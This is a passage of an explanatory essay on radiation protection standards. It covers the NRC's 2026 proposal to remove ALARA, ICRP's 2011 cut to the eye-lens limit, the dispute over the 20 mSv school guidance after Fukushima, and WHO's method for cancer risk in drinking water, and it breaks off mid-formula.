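The United States departed from ICRP's worker limit long before it questioned ALARA. In 1991 it adopted ICRP's public limit of 1 mSv but kept 50 mSv for workers, a decision the NRC attributes to its regulatory experience. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended preparing the case for a lower worker limit, but the commissioners refused. A broader attempt to update the rules drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters, mostly unfavourable, and the NRC abandoned it in 2016.

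In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed values that would separate safe doses from unsafe ones. The order said the existing models "lack sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics.

The NRC did not accept that criticism. It found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. It therefore proposed to keep the linear model and both annual limits, while removing ALARA from its regulations. The main changes are:

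| Rule | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker limit | 50 mSv a year | Same, but up to 100 mSv in one year under a simpler procedure |
| Public limit | 1 mSv a year; a licensee may apply for up to 5 mSv | 1 mSv a year; no fixed ceiling on applications |
| Constraint on releases | 0.1 mSv a year for many licensees | 0.25 mSv a year |
| Caregiver of a patient kept in hospital | 5 mSv, or more by exemption | 20 mSv per course of treatment |
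| Caregiver of a released patient | 5 mSv per release | 50 mSv per course of treatment |
| Duty below the limits | ALARA | "Graded approach to dose management" |

Under the graded approach, the actions required depend on the dose. Employers must already train workers who are expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those expected to receive more than about 5 mSv. Stricter measures would follow as doses approached the limit, but the NRC has left the details to guidance that it will issue after the rule. For doses to the public, a plant could satisfy the rule by doing a cost-benefit analysis only for those above 0.25 mSv a year.

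The simpler procedure for exceeding the worker limit lets an employer apply a worker's unused dose from earlier years to the current year. A worker who received 5 mSv in each of the last four years and nothing so far this year has used 20 of the 250 mSv that five years at the limit would allow. That leaves 230 mSv, of which the worker could receive 100 this year. ICRP's recommended limit allows 100 mSv over five years. The existing rules for special exposures already permit 100 mSv in one year, but they require a lifetime dose record and cap the lifetime total of such exposures at 250 mSv. The new procedure would exclude minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy.

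The change to releases makes little difference to an individual's risk. The NRC calculates that 70 years at 0.1 mSv a year adds about 0.04 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and 70 years at 0.25 mSv a year adds about 0.09. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) reports that David Garmon, an NRC official, described the new figure as a threshold for reporting and said plants would still have to record and monitor releases "down to zero".

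The NRC argues that its graded approach still meets the country's international obligations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety includes the ALARA principle, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards require optimisation. Whether the new approach amounts to optimisation depends largely on the unpublished guidance. The proposal clearly lets a plant decline a measure costing more than $5,200 per person-rem, but it is less clear whether the plant would have to adopt one costing less, such as the lead shielding in the valve example.

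#### The Department of Energy

The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories under its own radiation rules, and the executive order did not tell it to change them. In November 2025 the advocacy group NukeWatch published parts of a draft memo to remove ALARA from all the department's directives and regulations (*Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections*, 2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled the memo on 9 January 2026. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the memo gave the matter "high" urgency for companies in the department's pilot programmes for new reactors.

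Accounts of what happened next differ. A spokesperson said on 16 January that "ALARA standards have not been removed or modified", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*. McDermott wrote in July that the department had already stopped using the principle. Both could be true, since a department can decide to drop a rule, or stop applying it, before changing the written text.

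The department had also rewritten its orders for the new reactors without publishing them. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the new orders raised the dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation begins.

#### Where the rule stood in late 2026

The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. WXXI News reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. On 3 November the NRC published a final rule on licensing hearings under the same executive order (*Navigating Nuclear*, National Law Review, 2026). It does not appear to have published a final radiation rule by early December, so ALARA probably remained in its regulations then.

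Even a final rule might change little at first. Existing plants could keep their current programmes, and Nieh expects no major changes at them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, fears that without the requirement, companies will lose their incentive to maintain protective practices. Doses at newly designed reactors would test this better than doses at old ones, which already have shielding and protective habits in place.

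### If only the limit remained

The NRC's proposal treats reductions below the public limit as unnecessary for safety in themselves, and useful mainly as a margin against exceeding it. This is hard to reconcile with the linear model the agency has kept. Under that model, a worker who receives 40 mSv has four times the added risk of one who receives 10 mSv, though both are within the American limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects similarly to keeping the model without the duty to reduce doses that follows from it.

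Without optimisation, the limit itself has to be an acceptable dose for everyone who reaches it. The American worker limit of 50 mSv a year would probably not meet that standard, because ICRP rejected that figure in 1990 as too risky over a whole career. A regulator could lower the limit, but one number has to cover every job. A limit of 2 mSv would suit the valve replacement but prohibit an urgent repair that nobody could do with a dose below 10 mSv.

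A limit also applies to each person separately, so a plant can comply by hiring more people. If a job involves a total dose of 200 person-mSv, four workers can receive 50 mSv each or forty can receive 5 mSv each. Under the linear model, the expected number of cancers is the same in both cases. Optimisation encourages the plant to reduce the total dose.

Optimisation can also lower doses when new evidence raises the estimated risk, even if nobody changes the dose limit. The money value per unit of dose is proportional to the estimated risk, so if scientists doubled their estimate, the value would rise from $520 to $1,040 per person-mSv. The remote-controlled tool, at $1,000, would then be worth buying, and each member of the valve crew would receive 0.5 mSv instead of 2 mSv.

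## How does an agreed limit change when the evidence changes?

In 2007 ICRP kept its whole-body limit for workers at 20 mSv a year, although its estimate of the harm had fallen. In 2011 it cut the limit for the lens of the eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20. The lens has its own limit because the whole-body limit does not always prevent radiation from causing cataracts. For example, a doctor in a lead apron can have a low effective dose but a high dose to the eyes.

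### How radiation clouds the lens

The lens of the eye consists of transparent fibres. A layer of cells covers its front, and cells near the edge of that layer keep dividing and turning into new fibres. *ICRP Statement on Tissue Reactions and Early and Late Effects of Radiation* (Publication 118; Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues, 2012) describes the likely course of radiation damage. Radiation harms the DNA of some dividing cells without killing them. These cells then develop abnormally, move mostly to the back of the lens and become opaque fibres. Small cloudy spots merge into larger ones, which may eventually affect sight. In animals, no radiation cataract forms if researchers shield the dividing cells or stop them from dividing.

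All this takes years, and it takes longer after a small dose than after a large one. A poorly shielded radium source irradiated one patient over 11 years, and the patient needed surgery nearly three decades after the last exposure.

ICRP classes cataracts as a "tissue reaction", an effect that appears only above a threshold dose, unlike cancer under the linear no-threshold model. For practical purposes, the threshold is the dose that produces the effect in 1% of the people exposed. Scientists state it in grays, and one gray equals one sievert for X-rays and gamma rays.

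### The old thresholds

Until 2011 ICRP put the threshold for cataracts that impair sight at 5 gray for a single exposure and more than 8 gray for a dose spread over time. The old limit fitted these figures. A worker who received 150 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate

47 × 0.15 = 7.05 gray,

which is below 8.

The thresholds came from early studies of atomic bomb survivors and radiotherapy patients, which ICRP had reviewed in 1984. Most of these studies were too short to detect the slow effects of small doses. They included few people with doses below a few gray, and their methods often missed early clouding of the lens. A 1982 analysis of the survivors had already put the threshold at 1.5 to 2 sieverts.

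### The studies that undermined them

| Group | People examined | Exposure | Outcome counted | Result | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb survivors | 3,761, some 55 years later | One dose, up to more than 3 gray | Cataract surgery | Odds 39% higher at 1 gray | 0.1 gray (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.8) |
| Chernobyl clean-up workers | 8,607, after 12 and 14 years | Spread over time, 94% below 0.4 gray | Mostly early clouding | Odds of early clouding 40% to 50% higher at 1 gray | 0.34 to 0.50 gray, with no interval reaching above 0.7 |
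| Heart specialists and their staff | 116, and a control group | Years of X-rays, averaging 6 sieverts for the doctors | Clouding at the back of the lens | 38% of doctors, 12% of controls | None |

The survivor study, by Neriishi and colleagues (2007), is the strongest evidence of actual harm because it looked at cataract surgery, which people have when a cataract affects their sight. Later analyses of the same population raised the best estimate of the threshold from 0.1 gray to between 0.4 and 0.5, which is still about a tenth of the old figure for a single exposure. However, the survivors received their dose almost at once, whereas workers receive theirs over many years.

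Worgul and colleagues (2007) addressed that difference by studying Chernobyl clean-up workers, whose doses had built up gradually. The workers were 33 on average when exposed and 45 at the first examination, too young for much age-related clouding. About 20% of them already had early clouding. More advanced clouding also seemed more common at higher doses, but too few workers had it to rule out chance.

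The heart specialists were interventional cardiologists, who guide instruments through a patient's blood vessels while watching live X-ray images. They were about five years older than the controls, which is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. A similar study in Malaysia found clouding in 29 of 56 cardiologists and two of 22 controls. In both studies the average dose was so far above 0.5 gray that the results are little help in locating the threshold. In the first study, none of those with clouding had lost enough sight to need surgery.

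The studies gave good evidence of impaired sight after a sudden dose below 1 gray, and of early clouding after a gradual one, but not of impaired sight after a gradual dose of about 0.5 gray. However, doctors at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, had followed 1,828 workers with chronic radiation sickness for up to 35 years and reported no radiation cataracts, although doses ranged from 0.5 to 8 gray. Stewart and colleagues could reconcile this with the newer studies only by supposing that the Russian doctors counted just the severe cases or examined eyes differently.

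### What ICRP decided in 2011

On 21 April 2011 ICRP approved a statement that set the threshold for the lens of the eye at 0.5 gray, whether the dose comes at once or over a working life. It recommended a lens limit for workers of 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. The whole-body limits are the same, so the lens limit mainly affects workers whose eyes receive a higher dose than the rest of their body.

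The limit fell by a factor of 7.5, but the threshold for gradual exposure fell by at least 16. As a result, a full career at the new limit no longer stays below the threshold:

47 × 0.02 = 0.94 gray

To keep the 47-year total below 0.5 gray, the limit would have to be about 10.6 mSv a year. The actual limit is higher, so ICRP relies on optimisation, the duty to reduce doses below the limit, to make up the difference. That duty is therefore more important for the eye than it was under the old figures.

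ICRP left the public limit for the lens of the eye at 15 mSv a year because it considered a lifetime dose of 0.5 gray highly improbable for someone already protected by the 1 mSv whole-body limit. The threshold for diseases of the heart and of the brain's blood vessels also appeared to be about 0.5 gray, but ICRP set no new limit for them because the evidence was less conclusive and scientists did not know for certain which tissue the radiation damages. It warned doctors that some complex X-ray procedures could give patients such a dose.

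### From evidence to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1999 | A review finds some results consistent with no threshold for cataracts |
| 2007 | The survivor and Chernobyl studies appear; ICRP keeps its old thresholds and promises a review |
| April 2011 | ICRP recommends the new limit |
| November 2011 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes it in an interim edition of its safety standards, which it finalises in 2014 |
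| December 2013 | The European Union adopts it in the Euratom directive on radiation safety |
| January 2018 | New British regulations take effect |
| February 2018 | Deadline for EU states to put the directive into national law |
| December 2018 | Germany's new radiation protection act takes full effect |
| April 2021 | Japan's amended regulations take effect |
| July 2026 | The United States proposes to keep 150 mSv |

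ICRP took four years to respond to the 2007 studies, and Europe took almost seven more to make the new limit binding. In Japan the whole process took 14 years. The Radiation Council, which advises the Japanese government, recommended its approach to protecting the lens in March 2018 (Ministry of the Environment, Japan, 2013, updated 2022), and ministries took another three years to amend the regulations.

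Some of the delay occurred because national authorities waited for ICRP. Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009) advised the British government on behalf of its Health Protection Agency in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*. They called the new data "incompatible" with ICRP's view of the eye, and the agency's own review had concluded that the lens was more sensitive than ICRP assumed. They still considered 150 mSv a year satisfactory until ICRP had finished its review. They also gave ICRP's existing threshold as 1.5 gray, not 5.

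The IAEA acted within seven months because it was already rewriting its standards. The European directive was also part of a general revision, and it gave states four years to comply. Its basic limit is 20 mSv in any single year, which is stricter than ICRP's five-year average, though states may choose to use the average. France allowed the average until mid-2023 to give employers time to adapt.

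### Why the United States kept 150 mSv

The US NRC asked for public comment on the new recommendation in 2011, and in 2012 the commissioners told their staff to keep discussing the lens limit with interested parties. A July 2014 notice included a lower limit among its options (Safety+Health, *NRC mulls changes in radiation protection*). The NRC dropped the whole revision, including the lower limit, in 2016 as part of cuts to its workload announced that December (NRC, 2016), without deciding separately on the evidence.

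In its 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the new findings "preliminary" and adds that its annual limit of 150 mSv is already less than half of ICRP's threshold of 0.5 gray. That comparison is misleading because the threshold is a lifetime total. A worker who received the full limit every year would pass the threshold in the fourth year.

The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), the American counterpart of ICRP, gave the agency's position stronger support when it found in 2016 that the data did not yet justify a numerical estimate of a new threshold. But the NCRP recommended cutting the limit to 50 mSv a year. A regulator can therefore doubt the figure of 0.5 gray and still conclude that 150 mSv is too high.

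### Objections to the new limit

The evidence at low doses is thin. Stewart and colleagues report "great uncertainty" about the threshold for long-term exposure, the one that matters for workers. They also note that specialists disagree about whether early clouding always progresses to a cataract that impairs sight. In animals, spreading a dose over time reduces the damage, so the true threshold for workers may be higher than 0.5 gray.

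Despite its uncertainty, the survivor study was incompatible with a threshold above 0.8 gray for a single dose, far below ICRP's earlier figure of 5 gray. Its confidence interval also extended down to zero, so the new threshold could be too high as well as too low. The evidence was strong enough to reject the old limit but too weak to show that the right replacement was 20 mSv rather than 10 or 50.

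Another complaint is that ICRP (2011) released its statement before taking account of comments on the supporting scientific report. Anyone who disputed the science was therefore responding after ICRP had chosen the limit. ICRP's recommendations are not binding, and governments could consult before changing their laws, as the NRC did. This only partly answers the complaint, because a government that rejects a published ICRP limit has to explain why its workers should be allowed higher doses.

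Hospitals have to make most of the changes needed to meet the new limit. The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), which represents radiation safety professionals, reported "some concern" among its members about putting the limit into practice, and IRPA (2013) proposed changes to working methods in response. In a small study of radiologists who carry out procedures under live X-rays, estimated lens doses were 450 to 900 mSv a year. To comply, the radiologists would have to cut these doses by a factor of 23 to 45, using screens, lead glasses and different positions beside the patient. They would also need dosimeters near the eyes, since a badge under a lead apron does not record the dose to the head.

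But those doses were already three to six times the old limit, so much of the expense was overdue. A clouded lens is also less serious than cancer, because surgeons can replace it, and hospitals could argue that the money spent on preventing it would do more good elsewhere. That argument is stronger for measures that reduce the number of patients a doctor can treat than for glasses and screens, which are cheap compared with an X-ray suite.

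### What later studies found

Research since 2011 has strengthened the case that gradual doses cloud the lens. A 2018 study of about 67,000 American radiological technologists found that reported cataracts became more common as the dose rose, even among people who had received less than 0.1 gray. An earlier analysis of some 35,700 technologists had found only a marginal increase. Another 2018 study, of about 22,000 Mayak workers, found more cataracts at higher doses, contrary to the earlier reports from the plant.

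Neither group has shown a clear rise in cataract surgery with dose. The newer research supports ICRP's view that the lens is sensitive, but it is still unclear how often gradual exposure impairs sight. Harrison and colleagues add that the cataract data could also fit a model with no threshold. In that case, no limit above zero could prevent all radiation cataracts, and ICRP would have to choose a tolerable risk, as it does for cancer.

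### ICRP's review of the whole system

In 2021, ICRP began a review intended to produce a replacement for its 2007 recommendations. It published a list of topics for discussion, invited comments and held an online workshop that October, well before it had settled on any new numbers. The work was expected to take about a decade, so the new recommendations would appear around 2030 or later. ICRP normally publishes draft reports for comment along the way.

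ICRP is reviewing several of the assumptions behind its dose limits. One group is examining the assumption that small or slow doses do half as much harm per sievert as large, fast ones, and another is looking at how to calculate total harm. Others are studying heart disease and whether ICRP should keep dividing health effects into those with a threshold and those without. A change in any of these would not automatically change a dose limit, because ICRP also has to judge what risk is tolerable, which another group is working on.

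The unit of the lens limit is likely to change too. The present limit is in millisieverts (mSv), but ICRP chose the radiation weights in that unit mainly for cancer, and they tend to be too high for tissue reactions such as cataracts. ICRP therefore proposes to state the limit in grays and to reconsider the weights. For neutrons with a weight of ten, the present limit of 20 mSv allows only 2 milligrays, so an unweighted limit of 20 milligrays would allow ten times as much. The X-rays that cardiologists work with have a weight of one, so their limit of 20 mSv would become 20 milligrays.

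## Why did the 20 millisievert level fail to persuade people after Fukushima?

ICRP's dose limits are meant for situations where somebody controls the source of radiation and can shield it or switch it off. After a reactor accident the radioactive material is already in the soil, and keeping everyone below 1 mSv a year could mean emptying whole towns. For these situations ICRP recommends reference levels, and considers it generally inappropriate to plan to let people receive doses above them.

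Authorities are supposed to reject any plan that would leave people above the level, and to keep reducing doses even below it. If some people still exceed it, ICRP wants the authorities to investigate, but the excess alone need not lead to regulatory action.

ICRP's scientific secretary, Clement (2011), in *Presentation to the Japanese Cabinet Office*, gave these levels for the public, with time frames for Fukushima:

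| Situation | Time frame | Reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Months | 20–100 mSv |
| Living in a contaminated area | A few years | Lower end of 1–20 mSv a year |
| Long term | A decade or more | 1 mSv a year |

The levels are higher than the public limit because residents have to give up something to reduce the dose, such as a home, a job or a school. Radiation is just as harmful after an accident. At ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert, a year at 20 mSv adds about 1 in 1,000 to a person's lifetime risk.

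### From the evacuation zone to the playground

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and by the next evening the government had ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. In April it extended the evacuation to places further out where residents might receive 20 mSv within a year, the lowest dose in ICRP's band for emergencies. Japan's parliamentary inquiry counted more than 146,000 evacuees.

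Schools outside these zones were starting a new year. On 19 April the government issued guidance for them with a provisional "reference level of 1 to 20 mSv per year", as a protest statement quotes it (*Statement Concerning the Government's "Provisional Guideline for the Utilization of School Buildings"*, 2011). Officials converted the upper figure into a reading that a school could take in its own yard. They assumed that a child spends eight hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden building, where the dose rate is 40% of that outside:

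3.8 µSv per hour × (8 + 16 × 0.4) hours × 365 days ≈ 20,000 µSv = 20 mSv

Schools with higher readings had to restrict outdoor activities. Officials applied the same figure to parks, five of which exceeded it. An example notice from the education ministry (MEXT, 2011) advised visitors to stay no longer than about an hour a day, avoid the sandpit, and wash and gargle afterwards.

Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist at the University of Tokyo, became a special adviser to the cabinet on 16 March and announced his resignation on 29 April. In his statement, translated in *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso's Resignation*, he argued that schools running a normal timetable should keep to 1 mSv a year, or 5 in exceptional cases. He might have accepted 10 for a few months, with public warnings and special measures. From 2003 he had testified for the state against atomic bomb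 survivors who wanted more of their illnesses recognised, so he was not a habitual critic of the government.

By the day he resigned, 34,000 people and 800 groups had signed a petition against the 20 mSv level. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Fukushima and Hiroshima* recounts that about 350 parents and other Fukushima residents confronted officials in Tokyo and put soil from a schoolyard in front of them. Protesters also formed a human chain around the ministry, according to *MEXT Building Circled by a Human Chain*, a press release by the environmental group FoE Japan and its allies.

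On 27 May the ministry announced a target of 1 mSv a year or less for the time pupils spend at school. The Japan Times (2011) reported that this target, unlike the earlier rule, was non-binding. The ministry also offered to pay most of the cost of removing topsoil from schoolyards with readings of 1 µSv per hour or more.

The later steps applied to whole communities:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
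| August 2011 | The government makes 1 mSv a year its long-term goal for decontamination |
| December 2011 | It decides that it can lift evacuation orders where the yearly dose is certain to be below 20 mSv |
| April 2014 | It lifts the first order inside the 20 km zone, in part of the city of Tamura |
| Spring 2017 | It lifts orders in large parts of four more municipalities, leaving mainly the most contaminated areas closed |

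Officials could therefore tell a family that 1 mSv was the aim for their child's school and for the eventual clean-up, but that 20 mSv was low enough for them to go home.

### Did people misread a planning level as a safety limit?

Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano told reporters on 30 April that Kosako had misunderstood the guidance, which was "not at all intended" to allow children 20 mSv a year (Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2011). Children did not spend eight hours in the schoolyard every day of the year. Readings over concrete and asphalt were about half those over soil, and those inside school buildings about a tenth. By 28 April, readings at 11 of the 13 schools with restrictions had fallen below 3.8 µSv per hour.

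Measurements supported Edano's expectation. MEXT (2011) published dosimeter results for 55 schools, apparently projected over a year of school hours. The dose was below 0.5 mSv at 48 of them, between 0.5 and 1 mSv at six, and 1 mSv or more at one. These figures leave out the doses children received while living and playing in the same towns outside school hours, but they are far below 20 mSv.

There was also confusion about the level and about the effects of radiation. The Mainichi Daily News' *Radiation exposure standard for Fukushima students set at international maximum* wrongly described 20 mSv as an "internationally recognized maximum". In the first year of the prefecture's health survey, most of the evacuees who answered thought radiation was likely to harm later generations, an effect that researchers have not found even in the children of atomic bomb survivors. ICRP's list of lessons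 from the accident, which Clement presented that November, includes the misunderstanding of limits and reference levels.

In an essay published by GEPR (2012), an energy policy website, a scientist blames the confusion on people who equate risk assessment with risk management. Assessment rests on evidence, and the scientist includes in it the statement that nobody has confirmed a causal link between cancer and doses of 100 mSv or less. Choosing a protection level is management, which is policy.

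Officials themselves treated the planning level as a limit, so a better grasp of this distinction would not have settled the dispute. Parks stayed open without restrictions only if their readings were below 3.8 µSv per hour. Parents who took 3.8 to be the line between permitted and forbidden had correctly understood how it worked. Optimisation should have continued below that line, but it was hard to see in April. Edano wanted doses as low as possible, but he had no plan for the contaminated topsoil and preferred to keep monitoring. The offer to pay for its removal came only after the protests.

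### A risk without consent or benefit

Another explanation is that people understood the number well enough but objected to bearing the risk. Workers who receive 20 mSv in a year have chosen the job and are paid for it. Kosako pointed out that very few of Japan's 84,000 radiation workers received that much, and said he could not accept such a level for infants and schoolchildren. The schoolyard standard was six times the 0.6 µSv per hour at which a workplace area counts as radiation-controlled. FoE Japan's *How and by whom was it decided?* reports that the health ministry agreed children should not play in such areas, and the group said more than 75% of Fukushima's schools were contaminated to that level.

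Critics sometimes presented the risk as larger than ICRP's estimate. TIME reported that Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American medical group, put a child's risk of cancer from a year at 20 mSv at 1 in 200, five times the 1 in 1,000 calculated above. Much of the gap probably comes from counting all cancers and looking only at children, who are more sensitive to radiation than the all-ages average used in ICRP's coefficient. Parents had good reason to think that this average understated the risk to a six-year-old.

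United Nations human rights experts took a similar view. Anand Grover, the special rapporteur on the right to health, recommended in 2013 that evacuees be advised to return only where the added dose was below 1 mSv a year. The Japanese government replied that its criteria followed ICRP's recommendations. In 2018 Baskut Tuncak, the special rapporteur on hazardous substances, called on Japan to stop the return of children and women of childbearing age to areas above 1 mSv. The government said his statement relied on one-sided information and could cause needless fear about Fukushima.

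The government was right not to treat 1 mSv as the start of danger, but its answer did not address whether residents consented to the risk. Nobody had to move back, but public housing support for people who had left areas outside the evacuation orders ended in March 2017, and compensation for those ordered to leave was also temporary. A family that judged 5 or 10 mSv too much for a child increasingly had to pay for living elsewhere itself.

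Courts have given this view partial support. In 2017 the Maebashi District Court awarded damages to 62 of 137 plaintiffs, including people who had left areas not under evacuation orders, so it considered at least some of those departures reasonable. About 800 people from Minamisoma challenged the 20 mSv criterion directly after the government withdrew its advice that certain households there should evacuate. The Tokyo District Court dismissed their case in 2021 because it did not consider the withdrawal a decision that residents could contest, and neither court found that 20 mSv was unsafe.

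Return rates are weaker evidence, because many people would probably have stayed away whatever number the government had chosen. Naraha, which reopened in 2015, now has more than half as many residents as before the accident. Namie, which partly reopened in 2017 under the same criterion, has about a tenth as many. In official surveys, around half of Namie's households had decided not to return. The reasons people gave included the lack of medical care and their new homes elsewhere, as well as radiation and the state of the plant.

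### The top of the range

Edano defended 20 mSv as a line drawn in accordance with international standards. That fairly describes the evacuation criterion, because 20 mSv is the lowest value in ICRP's emergency band, but not the level for schools where lessons went on as usual. For people living in contaminated areas, ICRP advised the lower part of the band from 1 to 20 mSv, and the government took the highest value in it. Kosako overstated his case when he said that such a level was only for emergencies of at most a week or two, since ICRP's bands extend to months and years. But the 1 to 5 mSv he preferred was closer to ICRP's advice than the government's 20 mSv.

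Officials did have a practical reason to avoid 1 mSv. By the April formula it corresponds to

3.8 / 20 = 0.19 µSv per hour,

and with three-quarters of schools above 0.6, nearly every playground in the prefecture would have faced restrictions. A value of 5 mSv would have given 0.95 µSv per hour, almost exactly the reading at which the ministry offered to pay for new topsoil in May. An intermediate level was therefore workable within weeks, and the government might have been able to defend it as a first step.

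On 6 October the Radiation Council, which advises the government, drafted an opinion favouring the lowest possible values, set in stages between 1 and 20 mSv. arevamirpal::laprimavera (2011), a blogger who translated the newspaper report, called it "a mere formality probably at this point".

By then the government had promised 1 mSv in the long term. This was a goal for decontamination, but many residents took it as the level at which a place became safe, so decontamination seemed incomplete in a town at 3 mSv. Some specialists later argued for a target of 5 mSv, citing good results in the city of Date.

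### Trust before the number

Much of the distrust was older than the school guidance. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, that predicted where radioactive material would spread and what doses people would receive. Kosako complained that officials had not run it as the law required and had not released its results promptly. He also wanted them to publish estimates of children's thyroid doses across a much wider area. In the same weeks, the government had accepted 250 mSv as the limit for emergency workers and begun to discuss 500, a kind of policy-making that Kosako compared to a game of whack-a-mole.

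It was also unclear who had chosen 20 mSv. FoE Japan reported that no authority would admit to choosing the figure. A reporter told Edano that members of the Nuclear Safety Commission had suggested 10 mSv, but Edano said the experts generally agreed with the guidance. TIME reported that the prime minister's adviser then resigned in tears. After that, parents had little reason to accept the figure just because experts supported it.

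The dispute over schools seems to have arisen mainly because the government chose the top of the range for children, who had no say in it. The earlier secrecy made the dispute much worse, but loss of trust doesn't explain everything, because the protesters specifically wanted the 20 mSv standard withdrawn and the soil removed. The government met much of that demand within six weeks. Misunderstanding probably mattered more later, when people compared the return criterion with the goal of 1 mSv.

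### What leaving cost

Evacuation also caused deaths, including 51 that might have been preventable among patients hurriedly moved from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant. Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that death rates among residents of five evacuated nursing homes were about 2.7 times as high after the accident as before. Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 deaths from hardships that followed the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and life in shelters, more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. By 2013, the UN's scientific committee on radiation had found no health effects in the public that it could attribute to radiation exposure.

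As a rough comparison, 2,300 deaths among 146,000 evacuees would be 16 per 1,000, while a year at 20 mSv carries a lifetime risk of about 1 per 1,000. This exaggerates the difference, since the deaths include people made homeless by the tsunami, and some evacuees would have received much more than 20 mSv if they had stayed. In the first days, nobody knew how much worse the accident would become. Even so, the comparison is strong evidence against evacuating everyone above 1 mSv.

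About nine in ten of those who died were over 65. An 85-year-old in a nursing home was in far more danger from a bus journey than from a cancer that might take decades to develop. For a small child, the reverse was closer to the truth, so a single evacuation criterion could not suit both. The dangers of evacuation also did not justify 20 mSv in schools, because a digger could remove the topsoil there without anyone leaving home.

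### What ICRP changed

ICRP revised its accident guidance in 2020 in Publication 146 (Kai, Homma and colleagues, *Radiological protection of people and the environment*). For the long-term phase, the reference level should now be in the lower half of the band from 1 to 20 mSv a year, so no higher than about 10. The aim is to reduce doses progressively to 1 mSv a year, or lower if possible. A government that planned for people to live at 20 mSv a year would not be following this advice.

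ICRP also changed the emergency band, which used to run from 20 to 100 mSv. It now recommends a level that should generally not exceed 100 mSv for the early and intermediate phases together, and should be lower whenever possible. Because the band no longer has a lower bound, 20 mSv no longer looks like the recommended minimum.

Kai and colleagues also recommend a "co-expertise process", in which residents and specialists measure doses together and discuss what to do about them. Personal dosimeters are important for this, because neighbours can receive different doses depending on what they eat and where they spend time. Authorities should also check people for radioactive iodine in the thyroid during or soon after the early phase, and take particular care to protect children and pregnant women from it.

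Authorities still choose the reference level under the new guidance. ICRP wants them to involve residents in planning before any accident, but the guidance does not require the residents' agreement. A level of 10 mSv would still be ten times the limit that applied to the same people before the accident.

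## How did WHO settle on one extra cancer per 100,000 people?

The Japanese government could defend 20 mSv by pointing to ICRP's recommendations. WHO had no higher authority to cite when it chose a cancer risk level for drinking-water, and its 1984 guidelines called 10⁻⁵ "arbitrarily selected". A group of specialists drew attention to those words in WHO's *Potentially Toxic Microorganic Substances in Drinking-Water* (1987). The rest of the method is much more elaborate because it has to convert data on tumours in laboratory animals into a concentration in tap water. WHO needs the method only for chemicals that it assumes have no safe dose.

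### Chemicals with a safe dose

Most poisons do no harm in small enough amounts, because tissues have spare capacity and ways to protect themselves. For these, toxicologists look for the highest dose that caused no detectable harm in a study, usually of animals, and divide it by an uncertainty factor. The usual factor is 100: ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the tolerable daily intake (TDI), the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The guideline value follows from it:

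guideline value = TDI × body weight × water's share of the TDI / litres drunk per day

WHO normally assumes a 60 kg adult who drinks 2 litres of water a day. A chemical found in drinking water is usually also present in food and air, so when WHO lacks good data on those sources, it allots only 20% of the tolerable intake to water.

The pesticide dieldrin and its close relative aldrin show how this works. Dogs and rats tolerated 0.025 mg per kilogram a day. WHO chose an uncertainty factor of 250 because mice had developed tumours, and allotted water 1% of the tolerable intake:

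TDI = 0.025 / 250 = 0.0001 mg per kilogram a day

guideline value = 0.0001 × 60 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.00003 mg per litre

This calculation gives a dose that should be safe, with a margin. It doesn't use a probability of harm or estimate how likely harm is above that dose.

WHO treats dieldrin this way, despite the tumours in mice, because it does not appear to damage DNA. Some chemicals cause cancer indirectly, for example by injuring an organ, which must then grow new cells and may make errors copying its DNA. Doses too small to injure the organ should not have this effect. If a chemical mutates DNA directly, a single altered cell might be enough to start a tumour, so WHO assumes some risk at any dose.

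It is not always clear which group a chemical belongs to. The weedkiller alachlor causes tumours in rats, but the evidence that it damages DNA is equivocal, and WHO still calculated its guideline value as if no dose were safe. This fits the specialists' 1987 recommendation to assume no threshold for known or probable human carcinogens unless there was convincing evidence of one. Assuming no threshold can be expensive for waterworks, because the cancer models have often produced much lower guideline values than uncertainty factors would.

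### From rat tumours to tap water

Acrylamide is a residue in the polymers that waterworks add to make dirt particles clump together. WHO derived its guideline value of 0.5 µg per litre from a long-term study in which female rats drank water containing acrylamide and developed tumours of the mammary glands, thyroid and uterus.

To get from such a study to a concentration, WHO generally fits the linearized multistage model to the tumour counts. The model assumes that a cell becomes cancerous through a series of changes, and gives the probability of a tumour at a daily dose d as

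P(d) = 1 − e^−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + …)

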